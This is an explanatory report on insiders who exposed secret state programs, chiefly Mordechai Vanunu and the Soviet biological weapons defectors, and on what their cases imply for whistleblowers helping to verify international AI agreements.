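# Insiders who exposed secret state technology programs, and what their cases imply for AI lab whistleblowers

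## Which insiders are meant, and why do AI agreements raise the question?

Since the 1920s, a small number of technicians, scientists, military officers and contractors have revealed their governments' secret weapons or surveillance programs. Some went to newspapers, some to foreign governments, and a few to campaign groups or international inspectors. Several served prison time for it.

Their cases bear on whether insiders would report a state that cheated on an international AI agreement. Some researchers want states to agree to limit the development of advanced AI, which they fear could end in catastrophe. A state that signed such an agreement and then cheated would benefit from its rivals' restraint without limiting its own work, as Beri and Baker (2026) point out in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. It might, for example, hide an AI project from the body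 monitoring the agreement. Several proposals count on some of the project's engineers to report it, as one safeguard among others.

### How states check on one another

Treaty verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others comply, and the longest experience of it comes from nuclear arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare how much uranium and plutonium they hold and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then visit the declared sites to count, weigh and sample the material and to check the agency's seals and cameras. The United States and the Soviet Union also inspected each other directly. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk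 and watched every truck that left the gate. They kept this up for thirteen years, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

Disputes over verification can narrow a treaty or prevent one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Other points were also unresolved, and the treaty the two sides signed that year did not ban underground tests.

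Inspectors find it much harder to detect what a state has hidden than to measure what it has declared, and their record of finding hidden nuclear sites is poor. Baker notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. To find hidden sites, the agency relies on tips from national intelligence services, which have satellites, intercepts and human sources. Baker counts whistleblowers, spies and "loose-lipped accomplices" among the human sources.

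An AI project would be harder to spot by satellite than a uranium plant. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw about ten megawatts or more, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller sites. They also report that the research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large facilities, had located the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Research on better algorithms needs even less hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s supply. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

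Large AI projects have, however, needed many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 on Google's list for its first Gemini models. Those lists probably omit the people who build and maintain the data centres. Any of these people might notice a violation and report it, though automating AI research could reduce their number.

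*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to suggest that whistleblowers could help verify such agreements. They came second in its list of ten ways to detect unauthorised AI training or unauthorised data centres, after satellites and other remote sensing. The paper also notes that someone breaking the agreement could respond by tightening secrecy and keeping the organisation small. Koopmanschap and Barten later found whistleblower protections in five of the eight proposals they compared. Scher catalogued 28 mechanisms for checking limits on AI research and, in an informal ranking, put whistleblowers first among those aimed at covert projects. *Article X*, a draft treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, describes individuals with evidence as a "key source of information" for the agency the treaty would create, and *An International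 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for their protection and asylum.

None of this establishes that whistleblower programs would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates them as highly feasible, with less than a year needed to set one up, but that rating covers building the reporting channel, not whether anyone would use it. Baker and colleagues, who treat whistleblower programs as one of six layers of verification, call the programs' effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

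Researchers also disagree somewhat about what a method must do to count as verification. Wasil and colleagues use the word to mean that states can detect non-compliance, ideally with high reliability and before the cheater has gained a meaningful advantage. Scher uses it more broadly, for anything that gives one party better grounds for confidence in another. A reporting channel that nobody ever used might meet Scher's definition if the risk of a report kept governments from starting secret projects, but it would not meet the stricter one. The historical record is more useful for applying the stricter definition, since it shows who spoke and when but almost nothing about programs that governments never began for fear of exposure.

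### Insiders, whistleblowers, defectors, spies and leakers

An insider is a person who learned of a program by working in it or for the body that ran it, whatever they do with that knowledge. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A defector is an insider who leaves for another state and tells its government what they know. A spy covertly passes secrets to a foreign government, usually while still in the job. A leaker gives confidential material to outsiders without permission, most often to journalists, whether or not they are alleging wrongdoing.

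One person can fit several of these descriptions, and the choice between them often depends on what the speaker thinks of the act. Mordechai Vanunu was a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons. Hall (2026) calls him a whistleblower in *40 years later*, an article for a doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, but an Israeli court convicted him of treason and aggravated espionage. JTA reported that he later told Israel's Supreme Court he could not live in the country as "a convicted spy, a traitor, an enemy and a Christian".

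Edward Snowden, who gave journalists files from the US National Security Agency (NSA), was a leaker by any definition. His supporters call him a whistleblower. The US government charged him under the Espionage Act, and Keith Alexander, who ran the agency at the time, said that Snowden had "betrayed the trust and confidence we had in him", according to OPB's *A decade on, Edward Snowden remains in Russia* (2023). Snowden would also be a defector if he told the Russian government anything, which he denies. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was a spy and then a defector. He informed the US Central Intelligence Agency while he worked there, then left for the United States.

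The label has practical consequences for a treaty. Baker and colleagues argue that a government that has signed an agreement might regard a formal reporting program as legitimate, and might even let its engineers talk privately with foreign verifiers. It would not tolerate espionage in the same way. They also distinguish whistleblowers from employees who unintentionally reveal something in an interview. Most of the historical insiders had no formal reporting program, and their governments treated what they did as a crime or a betrayal.

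### Proof and admission

"Verifying" an insider's story can mean authentication, which shows that a document, photograph or person is genuine, or corroboration, which supplies independent evidence that the claim itself is true. Vanunu's newspaper, *The Sunday Times*, needed to know both that he had worked at the Dimona nuclear centre and that his account of it made technical sense. Hall writes that two nuclear experts, Frank Barnaby and Theodore Taylor, spent weeks going over his information.

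A claim's source and its truth need separate checks. The Iraqi informant code-named Curveball was a real engineer from Iraq, but the mobile germ-weapon laboratories he described to German intelligence did not exist. In 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites. The group never credibly showed where its information came from, but inspectors went to Iran and found the sites. Documents raise the same difficulty. Baker observes that documents an intelligence agency gives to inspectors might be fake, and that this is one reason some treaties let inspectors demand a visit to almost any location. Under such a treaty, inspectors can use a tip to decide where to look and rely on what they find there as evidence.

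The government responsible for a secret program can confirm it by official acknowledgment, a public statement that the program exists or existed. Implied admission is weaker: officials say nothing about the program but act in a way that makes little sense unless it is real, most often by prosecuting the person who described it. Israel has never officially acknowledged a nuclear arsenal, so the Jewish Press (2019) could write of an "alleged nuclear weapons program" in the same sentence that gave Vanunu's conviction for revealing its details. Hall reports that when Israel's Supreme Court upheld the restrictions on Vanunu that year, it cited the near-certainty that he would publish more if they ended. The court would have had little reason to worry about that if the program were not real.

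Still, a prosecution shows only that officials regard something in a disclosure as secret. It does not confirm the rest of the account, and prosecutors can also be wrong about what is secret. Any count of how long governments took to admit the truth therefore needs to list the two forms of confirmation separately.

### The cases

The historical cases most relevant to AI agreements meet three conditions: the claim concerned a program that a state ran or directed, the secret was technical, and the information came from someone with inside access. These conditions exclude Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the Pentagon Papers to the press in 1971, because those papers recorded how American leaders had made policy on Vietnam. They also exclude employees who expose fraud in private companies, although most of the statistics on how employers treat whistleblowers come from such cases. Excluding the atomic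 spies of the 1940s is harder to defend. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, meets all three conditions, but he was helping Moscow copy a weapon, which makes him a poor model for someone who reports a treaty violation.

Some of the remaining cases fit badly. Alexander Nikitin, a former Russian naval officer who wrote about the Northern Fleet's nuclear waste for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, said that he had used only open sources. If so, he had inside experience but disclosed no secret. In the Iranian case the secret was real, but the political group relayed it to the public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the source was an insider, a foreign intelligence service or both. Curveball qualifies only because governments believed him. He still belongs in the comparison, since a body that invites reports will receive false ones.

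The first channel in the table is the first outside recipient of the information. If a person's current situation is uncertain, the last column gives the last confirmed outcome.

| Year | Program | Person | First channel | Present status or last outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Germany's secret military aviation | Walter Kreiser | Press | Fled Germany after conviction |
| 1986 | Israel's nuclear weapons | Mordechai Vanunu | Press | Barred from leaving Israel |
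| 1988 | Taiwan's nuclear weapons work | Chang Hsien-yi | US government | Resettled in the United States |
| 1989 | Soviet biological weapons | Vladimir Pasechnik | British government | Died in 2001 |
| 1991 | Novichok nerve agents | Vil Mirzayanov | Press | Emigrated to the United States |
| 1992 | Soviet biological weapons | Ken Alibek | US government | Emigrated to the United States |
| 1995 | Iraq's banned weapons | Hussein Kamel | Jordan, then UN inspectors | Killed in Iraq, 1996 |
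| 1996 | Russian naval nuclear waste | Alexander Nikitin | Campaign group | Acquittal final in 2000 |
| 2000 | Iraqi germ laboratories (invented) | "Curveball" | German intelligence | Admitted lying in 2011 |
| 2002 | Iran's undeclared nuclear sites | Unknown | Exiled opposition group | Still unidentified |
| 2013 | NSA mass surveillance | Edward Snowden | Press | Russian citizen in Moscow |

Two of these cases are still developing. Vanunu left prison in 2004, and in July 2024 he wrote online that Israel had renewed all the restrictions on him for another year; the account has since disappeared, Hall notes. Snowden received Russian citizenship in September 2022, and his lawyer said in October 2026 that his wife and children were going through the same procedure, according to Lenta.ru's *Адвокат рассказал о получении российского гражданства женой и детьми Сноудена* (2026).

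Almost everyone in the table is there because he became known. Beri and Baker had the same problem when they drew thirty whistleblowers at random from public lists. The lists included famous people whose reports had been heard, but left out those who reported to no effect or never reported. The table's eleven rows can therefore show what happened to insiders who were heard, but not how likely an insider is to speak.

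## How was Mordechai Vanunu's account of Israel's nuclear arsenal checked, and what happened to him?

Mordechai Vanunu gave *The Sunday Times* production figures as well as photographs, so physicists could test his account by calculation. They began in 1986 and were still doing so in 2021. Most of what he described has held up, but his best-known figure, 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, is probably about twice the true amount.

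### Nine years at Dimona

According to the indictment against him, Vanunu worked at the Negev Nuclear Research Center, near Dimona, from November 1976 to October 1985 (Los Angeles Times, *Europe Peace Group Voices 'Profound Shock' at Vanunu Spy Conviction*, 1988). He was a junior technician among about 2,700 employees, but he worked in sensitive places. *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* (Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, 2021) mentions that he worked in the plant that extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel and in an installation that enriched lithium. The reactor turned the lithium into tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosive yield of a nuclear weapon.

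The extraction plant, Machon 2, lay underground next to the reactor. According to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, which draws on Vanunu's description, workers on the plant's fifth level also made bomb parts from plutonium, beryllium and a lithium compound, and convoys of unmarked cars carried the parts to an assembly site north of Haifa. On two consecutive nights in September 1985, Vanunu secretly took about sixty colour photographs in the complex, including some of a control room and of mock-up bomb components. He also had notes on how the plant ran.

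Hall reports that the centre's security office questioned him three times in 1984, once after a trip to France. The centre laid him off in early 1985, but his trade union got him reinstated, and he brought in the camera only after that. Hall writes that he eventually quit, but Peter Hounam, the reporter who broke the story, wrote in *Revealed* (1986) that he lost his job in a round of cuts along with 180 others.

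By 1985 Vanunu was demonstrating against government policy and had applied to join the Communist Party. The London Review of Books' *'No view on it'* calls him "a rational rebel". Hounam, in Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu* (2004), doubts that Vanunu would have spoken out over a handful of bombs kept as a last resort. Vanunu was alarmed by the start of tritium and lithium-6 production, which he took to mean hydrogen bombs, and by the fact that Israel's public and parliament knew nothing about it.

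### A month of checks

Vanunu left Israel in January 1986 with his films and notes and travelled to Australia. Oscar Guerrero, a Colombian photographer he met there, offered to find a newspaper for his story, and Hounam flew to Sydney. The first debriefing took twelve days. Hounam thought him a careful witness, partly because he readily admitted what a technician would not know.

Three years earlier, *The Sunday Times* had published diaries supposedly by Adolf Hitler that turned out to be forgeries, and *British journalism's greatest ever scoops* (Wilson, 2012) describes the newspaper as anxious not to repeat the experience. The newspaper brought Vanunu to London in September and questioned him for nearly three more weeks while it consulted scientists.

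Theodore Taylor, who had designed early American bombs and later run the Pentagon's atomic test program, studied the photographs and a transcript. He concluded that Israel had been a nuclear weapons state for at least a decade and that its program was more advanced than any earlier report had suggested. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, interviewed Vanunu in person and looked for scientific flaws in his story but found none. Scientists from Britain's nuclear industry agreed with both men but asked the paper for anonymity.

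When the paper asked Israel for a response, Israel refused to comment on the evidence but acknowledged that Vanunu had worked for its Atomic Energy Commission at Dimona, which confirmed his identity. The experts could then judge whether he understood the processes he described and whether the equipment in his pictures could carry them out, but they could not measure the plant's output. Barnaby said that the flow rates Vanunu quoted confirmed the quantities of plutonium, but later analysts have disputed this.

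Meanwhile Robert Maxwell's tabloid, the *Sunday Mirror*, had also obtained the story. The newsletter Debrief reports that Guerrero sold it some of the photographs. According to Amnesty International UK, Vanunu approached the tabloid himself, frustrated by the delay. Both accounts may be true. *Mirrorgate*, a later account of the affair, calls the *Mirror*'s article a "spoiler", meant to weaken the impact of the rival paper's investigation. Critics later alleged that Maxwell had also tipped off Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Hounam has since learned that a team was already under orders to follow Vanunu, so Mossad may not have needed the tip.

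On 30 September Vanunu disappeared. The editors met on 4 October, the day before publication, without their only witness. Peter Jenkins, the paper's senior political columnist, insisted that the story was untrue and probably a hoax. Several department heads wanted to delay or drop it. Hounam argued that Vanunu had probably been kidnapped and that this made the story stronger. Andrew Neil, the editor, overruled the doubters. In *Mordechai Vanunu*, a memoir of the case, Hounam recalls the managing editor muttering that this would be "Andrew's Hitler Diaries". The paper could publish without Vanunu because it had already recorded his testimony and shown it to experts. But those weeks of checking had kept him waiting in London, where he grew irritated with his minders and began to go out alone.

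### The plutonium calculation

*The Sunday Times* reported that Dimona produced 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs. The figure matches what Vanunu said about "buttons", the small pieces of plutonium metal that came out of the plant. Workers made nine a week, he said, each weighing 130 grams, and the plant ran for eight months a year, or about 34.6 weeks:

9 × 130 grams × 34.6 weeks ≈ 40 kilograms a year

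The reactor's power sets a limit on how much plutonium it can make. A reactor of Dimona's type produces roughly one gram per megawatt-day, that is, for each day it runs at one megawatt of heat. Forty kilograms would therefore take about 40,000 megawatt-days. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin assume that the reactor ran for the equivalent of 270 full-power days a year, and on that assumption it needed

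40,000 megawatt-days ÷ 270 days ≈ 150 megawatts

The declared power was 26 megawatts, which would yield about 7 kilograms a year. Either Israel had increased the reactor's power almost sixfold or the 40-kilogram figure was wrong. *The Sunday Times* chose the first explanation, reporting that the reactor was "probably" running at 150 megawatts and that a cooling system disguised the output.

The declared figure was too low. In 1961 the centre's director told visiting American inspectors that the reactor had three cooling loops of 13 megawatts each, so it could run at about 39. That would give roughly 10 kilograms a year. *Israel's Nuclear Inventory* (2025), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, cites a similar figure of 9 to 10 kilograms from a 1980 study for the US Congress. Even so, most analysts thought 150 megawatts far too high. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, they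 first estimated 40 megawatts, then raised this to 70 some time before 1977.

Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin went back to the transcripts of the debriefing and found a second way to work out the yearly output. Vanunu had described one stage of the process at which the liquid contained 0.17 to 0.18 grams of plutonium per litre and flowed at 20.9 litres an hour. The researchers took the midpoint, 0.175 grams, and assumed that the plant ran day and night for 242 days a year:

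0.175 grams × 20.9 litres × 24 hours × 242 days ≈ 21 kilograms a year

That is half the figure from the buttons, and it fits the reactor much better. The same liquid contained 450 grams of uranium per litre, so each kilogram of fuel had yielded about 0.39 grams of plutonium. The two researchers use a round figure of 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, which would take about 51 tonnes of fuel. Vanunu said that fuel stayed in the reactor for three months, which they interpret as three loads a year, or 17 tonnes a load. The original core held only about 8.5 tonnes. But Vanunu also said that the fuel rods were two inches (5.1 centimetres) thick, whereas the American inspectors' report of 1961 gave 3.56 centimetres. With rods roughly two inches thick, the same vessel would hold 16.8 tonnes.

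This agreement is better evidence for Vanunu's account than the experts' impression of him in 1986. He gave the flow rate, fuel cycle and rod thickness as separate facts, and a hoaxer would have had to work through the reactor physics in advance to make them match.

| Basis | Plutonium per year | Reactor power |
|---|---|---|
| Declared power | about 7 kg | 26 MW |
| Cooling capacity described in 1961 | about 10 kg | 39 MW |
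| Vanunu's flow rate, with tritium production | about 20 kg | 86 MW |
| Vanunu's count of buttons | about 40 kg | about 150 MW |

The power in the third row is higher than the plutonium alone would require because the reactor was also making tritium. Making tritium takes more enriched fuel, which lowers the plutonium yield to about 0.86 grams per megawatt-day. At that yield, producing 40 kilograms of plutonium would need more than 170 megawatts.

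Vanunu may have counted the plutonium buttons correctly but overestimated how much plutonium the reactor was producing. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin suggest that, without his knowing it, some of the buttons contained old plutonium that Israel was recasting for new weapon designs. If so, his count included all the metal the plant handled, not just the reactor's new output.

The researchers' own estimate also has weak points. Vanunu also mentioned flow rates of up to 35 litres an hour, which would bring the output back to about 36 kilograms if the plant had sustained them all year. The researchers reject a figure that high mainly because the reactor could not plausibly have supported it. Satellite pictures from 1971 and 2021 show no new cooling towers, so the researchers must assume that Israel upgraded the equipment inside the old ones or added another cooling system. They acknowledge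 that the public evidence cannot settle this.

### From plutonium to warheads

The scientists who advised *The Sunday Times* calculated that Israel had assembled at least 100 and perhaps 200 weapons, ten times the previous estimate. At ten bombs a year, that would take ten to twenty years. To reach 200, Israel would have had to produce the full 40 kilograms of plutonium every year since the mid-1960s, a decade before Vanunu arrived.

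Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin's lower production figures add up to about 390 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 1986. Vanunu said that each bomb used about 4.4 kilograms, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Plutonium Production*. At that rate, the whole stock would have made just under 90 bombs, so the newspaper's lowest estimate was probably a little too high even if Israel had put all its plutonium into weapons.

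Later estimates have varied widely. A 1996 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) concluded that Israel had made enough plutonium for 80 to 150 weapons by 1995. The Institute for Science and International Security put the arsenal at about 115 weapons at the end of 2014, as Informed Comment (2015) reported. Bush's *The Nuclear Whistle Blower* gives a range of 80 to 400.

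In November 2026 Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists estimated that Israel had about 90 warheads, much the same as in 2021, according to Israel National News' *Study* (2026). Israel has far more plutonium than that requires. An appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) puts the stock at 870 kilograms at the start of 2025, give or take 100, and at up to 1,150 if the reactor never reduced plutonium output to make tritium. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle cite a range of 800 to 1,000 kilograms, enough for 160 to 250 warheads. Their warhead estimate is lower because Israel probably keeps some plutonium in reserve and has a limited number of missiles and aircraft to carry warheads. The gap between 200 warheads and 90 therefore comes only partly from Vanunu's numbers, and the rest comes from a judgement about what Israel chose to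 build, which a technician in the separation plant could not have known.

Calculations by Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin support his account of the tritium work. They estimate that the reactor could make 50 to 60 grams of tritium a year. An arsenal of 100 warheads would lose about 55 grams a year to radioactive decay, assuming each warhead held 10 grams. His claim that Israel was also enriching uranium with lasers and centrifuges remains unproven, and he had no access to the areas where he said this was happening. Israel publicly acknowledged research on laser enrichment, but no public evidence shows that it ran a production plant.

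Governments already knew that Israel had the bomb. The CIA told President Lyndon Johnson in 1968 that Israel had made one, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel's Nuclear Weapon Capability*. Vanunu added knowledge of the program's size and sophistication, according to *Mordechai Vanunu, Israel and the Bomb* (Lewis, 2004). American specialists had inspected Dimona every year from 1965 to 1969, and it is unclear what they found. The separation plant was by then operating beneath what *The Sunday Times* called an "innocuous little used building". This is the most useful part of the case for treaty verification, because an employee could describe a facility that Israel had built to escape both inspectors and satellites.

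### Abduction, trial and prison

Vanunu had met a woman in Leicester Square who called herself Cindy and said she was an American tourist. Mossad's agents had instructions to do nothing in London that might harm relations between Prime Ministers Margaret Thatcher and Shimon Peres, so Cindy suggested a trip to Italy. When they reached a flat in Rome on 30 September, two men seized him, handcuffed him and injected him with a sedative. Agents then took him to Israel by sea. *The Sunday Times* later identified Cindy as Cheryl Bentov, the American-born wife of a former Israeli intelligence officer, according to JTA's *Woman Who Lured Vanunu Named*.

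For weeks Israel did not say where Vanunu was. The Guardian's *Israeli technician 'held for disclosing secrets'* (1986) reported that John McKnight, the clergyman who had converted him to Christianity in Australia, flew to Israel to look for him. On 9 November the government confirmed that it held him but did not explain how he had got there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Woman Reportedly Lured Vanunu Abroad*. On the way to a court hearing, Vanunu held his palm against the van window to show reporters a message written on it, which said that he had been "hijacked in Rome" and gave the date and his flight number. Israel's military censor asked police to investigate a British journalist over a report of the kidnapping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

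Vanunu's trial opened in August 1987 behind closed doors, and workers boarded up the courthouse windows. In March 1988 three judges convicted him of aiding the enemy in wartime, collecting secret information with intent to harm state security, and passing it on with the same intent. They wrote sixty pages, but the court released only one sentence, stating that he was guilty on all three counts. The law allowed the death penalty, but the prosecutor asked for life in prison, and Vanunu was sentenced to 18 years.

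Vanunu spent more than eleven years of his sentence in solitary confinement. His cell got no daylight for the first two and a half years, and the electric light was on day and night. Hounam could see from Vanunu's letters that his mental state was deteriorating. Amnesty International called the isolation cruel, inhuman or degrading while he was still serving his sentence. Hall reports that an Israeli member of parliament said the security services, not a court, had ordered it.

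Vanunu left prison on 21 April 2004 under terms that forbid him to leave the country, to speak to foreigners without permission, or to go within 500 metres of an airport or border crossing or 90 metres of a foreign embassy. He went back to prison for three months in 2010 for breaking these terms. Norway, Sweden and Ireland turned down his asylum applications because he could not apply from outside their borders. He married a Norwegian professor in 2015 but was still not allowed to leave. In September 2026 Hall said he was still confined to Israel and that the authorities were monitoring his phone and internet use.

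### Silence in Israel and abroad

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, a policy often called nuclear ambiguity. Its official line is that it will not be the first to "introduce" them to the Middle East. According to the Los Angeles Times in 1988, the uncertainty served to deter Arab enemies and help Israel avoid international controls on Dimona. Forty years after Vanunu's photographs appeared, Israel still keeps to the policy. SIPRI identifies two rare exceptions, when senior officials seemed to acknowledge the arsenal. In one, a minister suggested using nuclear weapons against Hamas fighters in Gaza and was later suspended from the cabinet.

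Israel's allies have helped it avoid acknowledging its nuclear arsenal. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* (2026) describes a reported 1969 understanding between President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir that Washington would not publicly challenge Israel's nuclear policy as long as Israel kept it ambiguous. Every president since Bill Clinton has reportedly signed a letter indicating that American arms control efforts would not target Israel (Beyond Nuclear International, 2024). An open admission could also put American military aid to Israel at legal risk, because the Symington Amendment forbids such aid to countries that acquire nuclear weapons illicitly.

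Israel faced few consequences for the abduction. Italy asked whether Israel had violated Italian sovereignty, and Israel promised "clarifications". Hounam complained in 2004 that neither Italy nor Britain had done anything in response, and argued that an Iraqi or Iranian with the same kind of evidence would have been treated as a hero. In May 2026, thirty Democratic members of Congress wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio asking for more openness about Israel's nuclear program.

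### The arguments over his punishment

Israel's case against Vanunu begins with his non-disclosure agreement, which he broke while the country was formally at war with most of its neighbours, who could read anything he told a British newspaper. American tolerance also depended on Israel staying ambiguous about its nuclear weapons, and the decision to end that ambiguity was the government's to make, not a technician's. The newspaper *Maariv* wanted a partly public trial as a deterrent, so that "all the other Vanunus" would see how far Israel could reach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missing Israeli Nuclear Aide Called Pro-Arab* (1986).

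His defenders reply that he did not sell information to a foreign power or work for one. Hounam, who testified at the trial, said that Vanunu had gone to a newspaper so that Israelis could learn the facts along with everyone else, and that he would have been arrested if he had tried something similar in Israel. His lawyer, Avigdor Feldman, argued that he had disclosed nothing new and had only wanted to start a debate. Feldman's claim that nothing was new is hard to reconcile with Hounam's claim that Israelis had facts to learn, unless foreign governments knew what Israeli voters did not. Joseph Rotblat, the Nobel laureate, called Vanunu a sincere whistleblower.

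Much of the dispute is about whether Vanunu did any harm, and little public evidence shows that he did. American military aid continued. A European peace activist predicted in 1988 that an Arab bomb would follow Israel's, but no Arab state had one by 2026. Israeli officials seemed pleased in 1986 that the publicity made their deterrent more credible, and some observers wondered whether the affair was a ruse. The court may have heard evidence of damage that outsiders have not seen. Still, the judges convicted him of intending to harm the state, and that intent is hard to reconcile with his giving the evidence to a newspaper when he could have sold it to an enemy.

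The punishment may have deterred others. Kristensen and Korda (2022) write that people with knowledge of Israel's program have been "understandably reluctant" to talk since Vanunu's kidnapping and imprisonment. Some of them would have kept quiet anyway, out of loyalty or because they thought Israel needed the bomb.

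## How were the Soviet biological weapons scientists who defected received?

British and American officials believed Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior scientist to defect from the Soviet biological weapons program, but for years they told the public nothing about him. Ken Alibek, who followed him in 1992, became well known in Washington. Alibek's account of his own work has largely held up, but specialists have rejected several of his later claims, mostly about things he had not seen.

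### A treaty without inspections

The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969. Britain, which had already given up its own, wanted a treaty to ban them everywhere, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1971. Washington and Moscow then removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), a summary of the long history he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas. The two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons but gives nobody the right to check compliance.

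A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own program. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian body that used ordinary biotechnology as its cover. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research and production sites across Biopreparat and three ministries. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the history, puts the total staff at 65,000, of whom only a few are known to have defected.

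University of Maryland slides on the programme's history (2019) describe how the institutes hid their purpose even from their own employees. They told most employees that the work was civilian, and some that it was for defence against germ weapons. Very few were cleared to know the real purpose, including about 30 of the 4,200 people at Vector, a virus institute in Siberia. Domaradski, a senior Biopreparat scientist, scoffed that only someone very naive could have missed what the work was for. Many more people probably guessed than officially knew, but a guess would have been weak evidence to take to a foreign government.

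Biopreparat's scientists also said later that nobody had told them about the treaty. *Pravda* reported that it had come into force but left out its first two articles, which contain the ban. KGB officers assured staff that the Americans were doing the same work, and for a time American agencies encouraged that belief. After 1969 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the American program had secretly continued. Leitenberg, who calls this "incomprehensibly foolish", found no trace of it in the Soviet leadership's papers and concludes that it did not affect the decision to break the treaty. However, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the book leaves open the possibility that the deception reinforced what Soviet officials already thought.

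### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military microbiology site called Compound 19. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified American records. The first report came out that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt, and the CIA thought the evidence was too weak to blame a weapons accident. Analysts then reviewed satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

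Soviet officials said the victims had eaten infected meat, and accused Washington of stirring up tension. Most American agencies were unconvinced. By 1980 they saw a "high probability" that weapons work was continuing at the site, according to the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*. The State Department agreed that the accident pointed to stocks of a biological weapon, but did not think the evidence showed current production.

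The American case had gaps. Because people kept dying for nearly two months, analysts supposed that the first victims had inhaled spores and that later ones had eaten meat from contaminated cattle. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to review the evidence. He objected that the reports, mostly second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors, contained no sign of the intestinal disease that contaminated meat would cause. This made him doubt the sources altogether. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time said he had noticed nothing unusual.

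Other scientists pointed out that the spores could have escaped from defensive research, which the treaty allows. They also had reason to distrust the accusers. The Reagan administration had charged Soviet allies with using a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and the charge turned out to be unsubstantiated.

Meselson went to Moscow in 1986 and told American officials afterwards that the Soviet story "seemed to hang together", though he still wanted it checked. The State Department complained that he had not asked tough questions. In April 1988, Soviet scientists presented autopsy data at meetings he had arranged in the United States, and he called their explanation "completely plausible". A CIA report rejected it the next month. The Soviet account explained why so many of the dead were men partly by saying that the head of a household always got the largest portion of meat.

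Neither side had a witness from inside Compound 19, and Meselson was right that second-hand reports could not prove the American case. He held the Soviet evidence to a lower standard, although it came from officials who would not let him visit the city.

The Russian government finally let Meselson's team into Sverdlovsk in 1992 and again in 1993. Autopsy slides showed that the victims had inhaled anthrax spores. The team mapped where the victims had been and compared the map with wind records. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind, south from the military site, and livestock had died farther along the same line. The team concluded in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that the anthrax had come from the site. Meselson and American weapons specialists continued to disagree about how much had escaped, which mattered because a very small amount would have been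 compatible with defensive research. People from the program later said that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter.

### Pasechnik's debriefing

Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main research centres, an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989. Christopher Davis of Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, who helped debrief him, said in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an interview for American television, that his heart sank when he read the first message about Pasechnik's disclosures. He learned from it that at least part of the Soviet program was meant for use against whole populations, not just troops on a battlefield.

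Davis and his colleagues already believed the Soviet Union had a large secret program. They knew "the bones", he said, but had little detail, especially about weapons. Over several months Pasechnik described a network of institutes that had been working behind a civilian front since the early 1970s. The British brought in American officials very early, and reports went to the prime minister and the president.

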